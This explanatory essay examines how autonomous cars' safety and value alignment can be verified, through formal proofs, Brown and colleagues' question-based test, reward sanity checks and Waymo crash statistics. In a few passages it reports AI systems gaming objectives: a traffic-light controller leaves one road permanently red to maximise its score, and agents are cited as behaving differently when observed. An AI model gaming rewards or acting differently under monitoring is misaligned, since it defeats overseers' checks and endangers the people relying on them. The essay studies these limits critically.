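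These theorems are sound, but a carmaker doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can write one that is easy to check and throw away any version it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper can still keep a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and excludes everything it must refuse, without reaching a verdict on the rest. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the trouble came from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. A time limit also makes every rule checkable, but for some programs the check takes about as long as running them to the limit, and a car would need such checks for an enormous number of situations.

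The more practical worry is how long checking takes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results showing that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also says that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Keeping 1.5 metres from a cyclist is a narrow problem, and Ghalan and colleagues answered their narrow question in minutes.

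*The Alignment Trap* (2025) adds that safe policies make up a vanishing share of all possible policies. That would matter if someone picked policies at random, but rarity alone doesn't make safe policies hard to find. Whole numbers are easy to write down, even though they also make up a vanishing share of the number line.

### What lies outside the proof

A sceptic can accept all these theorems and still argue that the danger lies in their assumptions. The proof that a car keeps a safe gap assumes that the car measures the gap correctly, that the driver in front brakes no harder than expected, and that people want the car to keep that gap.

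Designers can partly account for perception errors in the proof. If the sensors are never wrong by more than two metres, a car that needs a gap of 29 metres is still safe if it keeps 31. Only data can show whether the sensors always stay within that limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use independent sensor systems to keep the amount of data needed manageable. Two systems that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours if their failures are independent, but thick fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time.

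The proof also relies on assumptions about other drivers, such as a limit on how hard they brake. Because the limit is written down, a car can measure how hard the vehicles around it brake and keep a larger gap if they exceed it. After a crash, investigators can find out whether the car broke its rule or another driver went beyond what the designers had assumed. This would be hard with a single neural network and no stated assumptions. Proofs are therefore worth having even where the assumptions sometimes fail.

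Mathematics is much less useful for choosing what to prove. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, trained software to control the traffic lights at a simulated crossroads. To cut emissions, they rewarded it for reducing the number of vehicle stops. It learned to keep the light permanently green for one road and red for the other. Vehicles on the first road never stopped and those on the second stopped only once, so this gave the best possible score. One could have correctly proved that the software was optimal by this measure, even though it left drivers on the second road waiting indefinitely.

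Asking people what they value before writing the requirement should catch such a crude error. But Dennis and Fisher (2024), who helped verify the aircraft's choices, don't think that eliciting stakeholders' values is enough to guarantee that an ethical machine is correct, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. Their doubt deserves to be taken seriously because they have more reason than most to hope that a proof could provide that guarantee.

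A maker can still prove something useful if it keeps the claim narrow. For example, it could prove that the car never chooses to pass a cyclist when it expects to leave her less than 1.5 metres, as long as its sensors are accurate to 10 centimetres and she holds her line. That is a much weaker claim than "provably aligned with its user's values", but a cyclist could tell from it how much room to expect and what would have to go wrong for the car to come closer.

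## Whether tests can show that a car shares a person's values

It is harder for an owner to check whether a car shares her priorities than for a cyclist to check with a tape measure that it leaves the promised 1.5 metres of space. The owner can't watch the car in every situation and may not be able to write her priorities down. A car could learn them from her answers to questions, but a buyer is usually considering a finished car and only needs to know whether it suits her.

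### A driver's test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a "driver's test" of whether a car shares a person's values. The tester turns one person's values into a short list of questions that any car can answer. The tester only needs to find out whether the car would act as that person wants. This is easier than finding the car's exact weights, because many different weights lead to the same driving.

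The definition of alignment uses the owner's own objective. For any situation the car could be in, the tester compares the best score the owner could get from there with the score she would get if the car drove in its own way:

loss = score of the best possible driving − score of the car's driving

A car is exactly aligned if the loss is zero in every situation, and approximately aligned if the loss never exceeds a tolerance, ε. In the overtaking example, for an owner with a *w* of 4, the penalty is 14 if the car waits for a gap, 20.8 if it stays behind and 21 if it squeezes past. With a tolerance of 5, only a car that waits is aligned with her. With a tolerance of 7, all three cars are. Squeezing past qualifies even though it puts the cyclist at 25 times the risk of staying behind, because the definition gives the cyclist's safety only as much weight as the owner does.

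The main theorem assumes that the car is rational, meaning that it always does whatever scores highest on its own objective. It also assumes that this objective is a weighted sum of the same features the owner cares about, such as delay and risk. Under these assumptions, a tester can work out from the car's answers how it will drive in untested situations.

### Two questions about overtaking

Suppose each car gives a weight *a* to its passenger's inconvenience (seconds lost plus discomfort) and a weight *b* to the cyclist's risk. Squeezing past then has a penalty of *a* + 5*b*, waiting for a gap has a penalty of 10*a* + *b*, and staying behind has a penalty of 20*a* + 0.2*b*. The owner's weights are *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, so she wants the car to wait for a gap.

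Each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, with *a* on one axis and *b* on the other. The tester first asks whether the car prefers waiting to squeezing past. If it does, 10*a* + *b* is less than *a* + 5*b*, so *b* is more than 2.25*a*. This rules out every pair on one side of a straight line across the plane. The tester then asks whether the car prefers waiting to staying behind. If it does, *b* is less than 12.5*a*. The remaining pairs form a wedge, and a car with any of these pairs waits for a gap.

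| Car's weights (*a*, *b*) | Prefers waiting to squeezing past | Prefers waiting to staying behind | Result | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | no | yes | fail | squeezes past |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | pass | waits |
| 1, 12 | yes | yes | pass | waits |
| 1, 20 | yes | no | fail | stays behind |
| 0, 0 | no | no | fail | anything |

Two questions are enough for infinitely many possible cars because the wedge has only two edges. A third could wrongly fail a suitable car. For example, the owner very slightly prefers staying behind to squeezing past (20.8 against 21), while a car with weights of 1 and 3 ranks them the other way round. That car would fail a question about those two options, although it would always wait, as she wants. Brown and colleagues warn that tests built from people's answers can be too strict in this way. A good question instead compares the best option with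 a worse one.

With more features, each answer rules out part of a space with more dimensions, and software can discard any question that rules out nothing more than the others do. In one small grid world, where a robot had to reach a goal and stay out of the water, two questions were enough to verify any rational robot.

The team also proves that two artificial environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment everywhere, as long as the possible situations and the owner's objective stay the same. In each environment, the car can stay in its current situation or gamble between the best and worst ones. Suppose the owner rates being stuck behind a cyclist at 0.7, where 0 is the worst situation and 1 the best, and tolerates an error of 0.05. A car that declines a 65 percent chance of the best situation but accepts a 75 percent chance must give being stuck a rating between 0.65 and 0.75,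 which is within 0.05 of the owner's. Nobody could run this test on a real car, because the tester would have to see the car's choice in every possible situation and the owner would have to know her own rating of each.

### From simulated people to real ones

Most owners can't state their weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from comparisons between drives. They first tried this with a simulated person in the driving simulator that Sadigh and colleagues had used. The software collected 10, 25, 50 or 100 of this person's answers about which of two drives was better, then removed redundant questions and those where the two drives were almost equally good. Accuracy improved up to about 50 answers and hardly at all after that. The best tests classified every candidate objective correctly, and one of them used only six of the original 100 questions.

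The team counted an objective as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the suitable questions in a pool of more than 1,000. The six questions therefore predicted the result of a much longer test of the same kind. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the questions can predict how a car would drive.

In a pilot study that used answers from real people, who were the researchers themselves, the best test was right 72 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the researchers had tried to make about half of the candidate objectives aligned. They marked each objective by looking at one drive it produced and calling it aligned if the drive looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as "unjustified", because an objective can produce one sensible drive and still go wrong in situations that didn't come up in that drive. Some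 of the errors may therefore come from the marking and not from the test.

Real people would probably do worse than simulated ones even with perfect marking. The simulated person had one fixed set of weights on the features that the test used, but real people may care about things the test leaves out, and they change their minds. If a driver departed from her usual answer 12 percent of the time, about as often as people did on divisive questions in the kidney studies, all six of her answers would match her usual ones only 46 percent of the time (0.88⁶). The remaining tests, more than half, would contain at least one unusual answer and fail a car that suited her perfectly.

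Dropping the close calls makes such errors rarer, but it also lets more cars whose values differ from hers pass the test. In the pilot, accuracy first rose and then fell as the team dropped more close calls.

If a test is right 72 percent of the time, the chance that a car that passes suits its owner depends on what share of all the cars suit her. Suppose 100 cars in 1,000 do, and the test is wrong 28 percent of the time for suitable and unsuitable cars alike. It passes 72 of the suitable cars and 252 of the 900 unsuitable ones, so a car that passes has a 22 percent chance of suiting her. That is higher than the 10 percent chance before the test, but too low to justify certifying the car.

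Later researchers have mostly built tools for engineers and robots, not for buyers. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the robot assesses whether it has seen enough demonstrations. Eleven people rated how well the learned behaviour matched their intentions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well an objective's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. In another study of 11 people on a simple simulated task, using this measure raised the success rate at picking objectives that led to good behaviour by 41 percent. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same measure to help people adjust an objective for landing a simulated spacecraft.

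In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, Karnan (2024) had people score physical robots moving among humans. The scorers generally preferred a robot that combined learned and conventional navigation to one that used either alone. Such scores measure people's opinions of behaviour they have seen, so they are useful for assessing everyday manners but not rare emergencies. None of these studies repeated the driving pilot with ordinary drivers, which is the experiment most needed to follow up the 72 percent figure.

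### Eight checks on an objective

Some comparisons have an answer nobody would dispute, so a tester can use them without asking the owner. Knox and colleagues applied one of eight "sanity checks" for objectives when they compared a drive that ends in a crash with leaving the car parked. They tried the checks on 19 papers about training cars by trial and error, and looked at 10 of those papers in detail.

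| Check | Sign of trouble | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The objective rewards a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | It ranks two drives the opposite way to people | 7 of 9 preferred the crash |
| Tolerance of risk | It accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The car scores well by driving badly | One mild case, in a racing game |
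| Missing outcomes | It leaves out something people care about | Not counted |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted it until the car drove well | All 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

An objective that fails any of the top four checks has a flaw, while failing any of the other checks is only a warning sign. On risk, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine objectives.

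Reward shaping can cause problems that are easy to miss. In one paper, the reward function penalised lane changes, which could discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a racing game, the designers rewarded the car for keeping to the centre of the track, so it never learned the best racing line.

The finding on trial and error matters most for values. If engineers keep raising *w* until the car in their simulator stops hitting cyclists, the number they end up with depends on the simulator and the learning algorithm as much as on anyone's view of what cyclists deserve. The same number may produce quite different driving on another road.

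The checks apply both to objectives that software has learned and to those people have written. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned objective without already knowing the right one, so they offer the checks as a partial substitute. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no other general method for validating driving objectives. It describes some of the checks as impractical to do by hand, since nobody can think of every loophole in a task as complicated as driving. It suggests that software which generates critical scenarios could be a first step towards automating them.

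Passing these checks would show that an objective isn't absurd, but the objective could still be wrong for a particular owner, because objectives with a *w* of 1 and a *w* of 20 can both rank a parked car above a crashed one.

### What crash figures establish

People outside a company usually can't inspect the objective its cars follow, so they judge the cars by their crashes. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars were in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers, and in 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

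Waymo made this comparison itself, and it raised the human injury figures to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive, a reduction of 68 percent. The result varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

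The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in the years studied, and they often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to hurt. But empty seats can't explain the drop in injuries to cyclists, which is about as large as the overall drop. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, adds that driverless cars were unlikely to have struck the other vehicle or been the main contributor to the crash.

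This is strong evidence that the cars hurt fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. Nearly everyone values that, so the figures are relevant to whether a car shares a person's values, but they measure the car's priorities and its skill together. A car with quick reactions could pass every cyclist at 90 centimetres, which cyclists might hate, and still hit fewer of them than human drivers who leave two metres.

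Waymo's figures also cover only surface streets, because the company compares its cars with human crash rates on those roads. In November 2026, Californian regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the regulators acted because of repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) says the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo's figures and the regulators' finding can both be right, since the figures don't cover freeways.

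### How many clean miles a rare failure takes

The worst failures are rare, so a fleet may drive a long way without one. How much that shows depends on the number of miles. If a failure happens at an average rate of *r* per mile, and failures are independent, then

chance of no failures in *n* miles = e^(−*rn*)

When *rn* is 3, the chance of no failure is about 5 percent. After *n* miles without a failure, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that something happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without it happening. If it happens once, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

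Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities and a 100 percent reduction in each. The table applies the formula to these cities, with rates per million miles.

| City | Million miles | Highest plausible rate (3/*n*) | Human rate | Chance that a fleet with the human rate would have no such crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.142 | 0.17 | 3% |
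| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.348 | 0.22 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's true rate is almost certainly at least 70 percent below the human rate. In Austin, it is probably below the human rate too, but the data can't show by how much. In Atlanta, a fleet that drove no better than people would have had about a one-in-seven chance of the same clean record, so the Atlanta figures alone don't show that Waymo drives better than people there. The data from all the cities together make it likely that it does.

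The overtaking example would require far more trials. An operator would need 600 million passes without a death to show that the risk of death per pass is below five in a billion, and three billion to show that it is below one in a billion. If its cars overtook 100 million cyclists a year, reaching those totals would take six years and thirty years.

Measuring the gap is much quicker, and a regulator could collect the data in an afternoon. If the car leaves at least 1.5 metres on each of 300 passes, the same formula gives 95 percent confidence that it does so at least 99 percent of the time on similar roads. The gap is only a rough guide to risk, but cyclists also care about it for its own sake.

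### When the software changes

This arithmetic holds only if the car stays the same, but companies keep updating their software. It takes 20 million clean miles to show that a fleet causes serious injuries less often than human drivers in Los Angeles. If the company replaced the software every 10 million miles, no version would drive enough miles to show this.

Waymo replies that it approves each software release separately, before it goes on the road, and doesn't use the crash record to decide whether the software is safe enough. It also has a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is reasonable. It then uses the crash record to check whether this process works. This is sensible, because a company that has approved many good versions has earned some trust in the next one. That trust should shrink when the company changes what the cars do, for instance by sending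 them onto freeways. It also doesn't extend to the cars' priorities, because Tesla could make its Standard profile a little faster tomorrow and the change might not show up in the crash figures for months.

A short test is easier to repeat after each update. The test by Brown and colleagues works on any rational car, so a company could run the same six questions on every new version overnight. But engineers who knew the questions could adjust the car to pass the test, so an outside examiner would have to keep some of the questions secret.

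The examiner would also have to ask the right questions. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies when a system that meets a sample of requirements will also meet unseen ones from the same population. Its guarantees apply to that population, but they don't establish whether the population captures what people intend. If an examiner drew every question from dry summer commutes, a pass would give no assurance about how the car would behave on ice.

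### Cars that aren't rational agents

The six questions also work only if the car's answers match its driving. A neural network that learned to steer by imitation may have no objective to ask about. Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can only watch what such a car does, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. For example, a car that usually waits behind cyclists but squeezes past at random 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of passing a test of 20 encounters.

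*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that a finite test of a chatbot's behaviour reveals nothing about its behaviour outside the tested conditions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know someone is observing them. A car less capable than these agents can also behave differently in a test if its maker programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' emissions.

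In the test's defense, some cars come close to being rational in the required sense. If a car uses a planner like the one Rao, Tang and colleagues built, engineers can read its preferences directly from the scores it gives to trajectories. The tolerance ε also allows for cars that depart slightly from their objective. If engineers can see only a car's actions, they could try the approach of Brown and colleagues, who put robots into carefully chosen situations and checked what they did. In simulated grid worlds, the best method of choosing situations almost always gave the right verdict, though it occasionally passed a robot that should have failed.

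A tester can also settle for a limit on how often the car errs, rather than showing exact alignment. If the car waits correctly in all of 60 overtakes, she can be 95 percent confident that it errs less than 5 percent of the time. If it does so in all of 3,000, which is easy to run in a simulator, she can be equally confident that it errs less than once in a thousand. But the limit applies only to overtakes like those she tested. She would need separate runs for wet roads, darkness and a cyclist who wobbles, and she would have to think of each condition beforehand.
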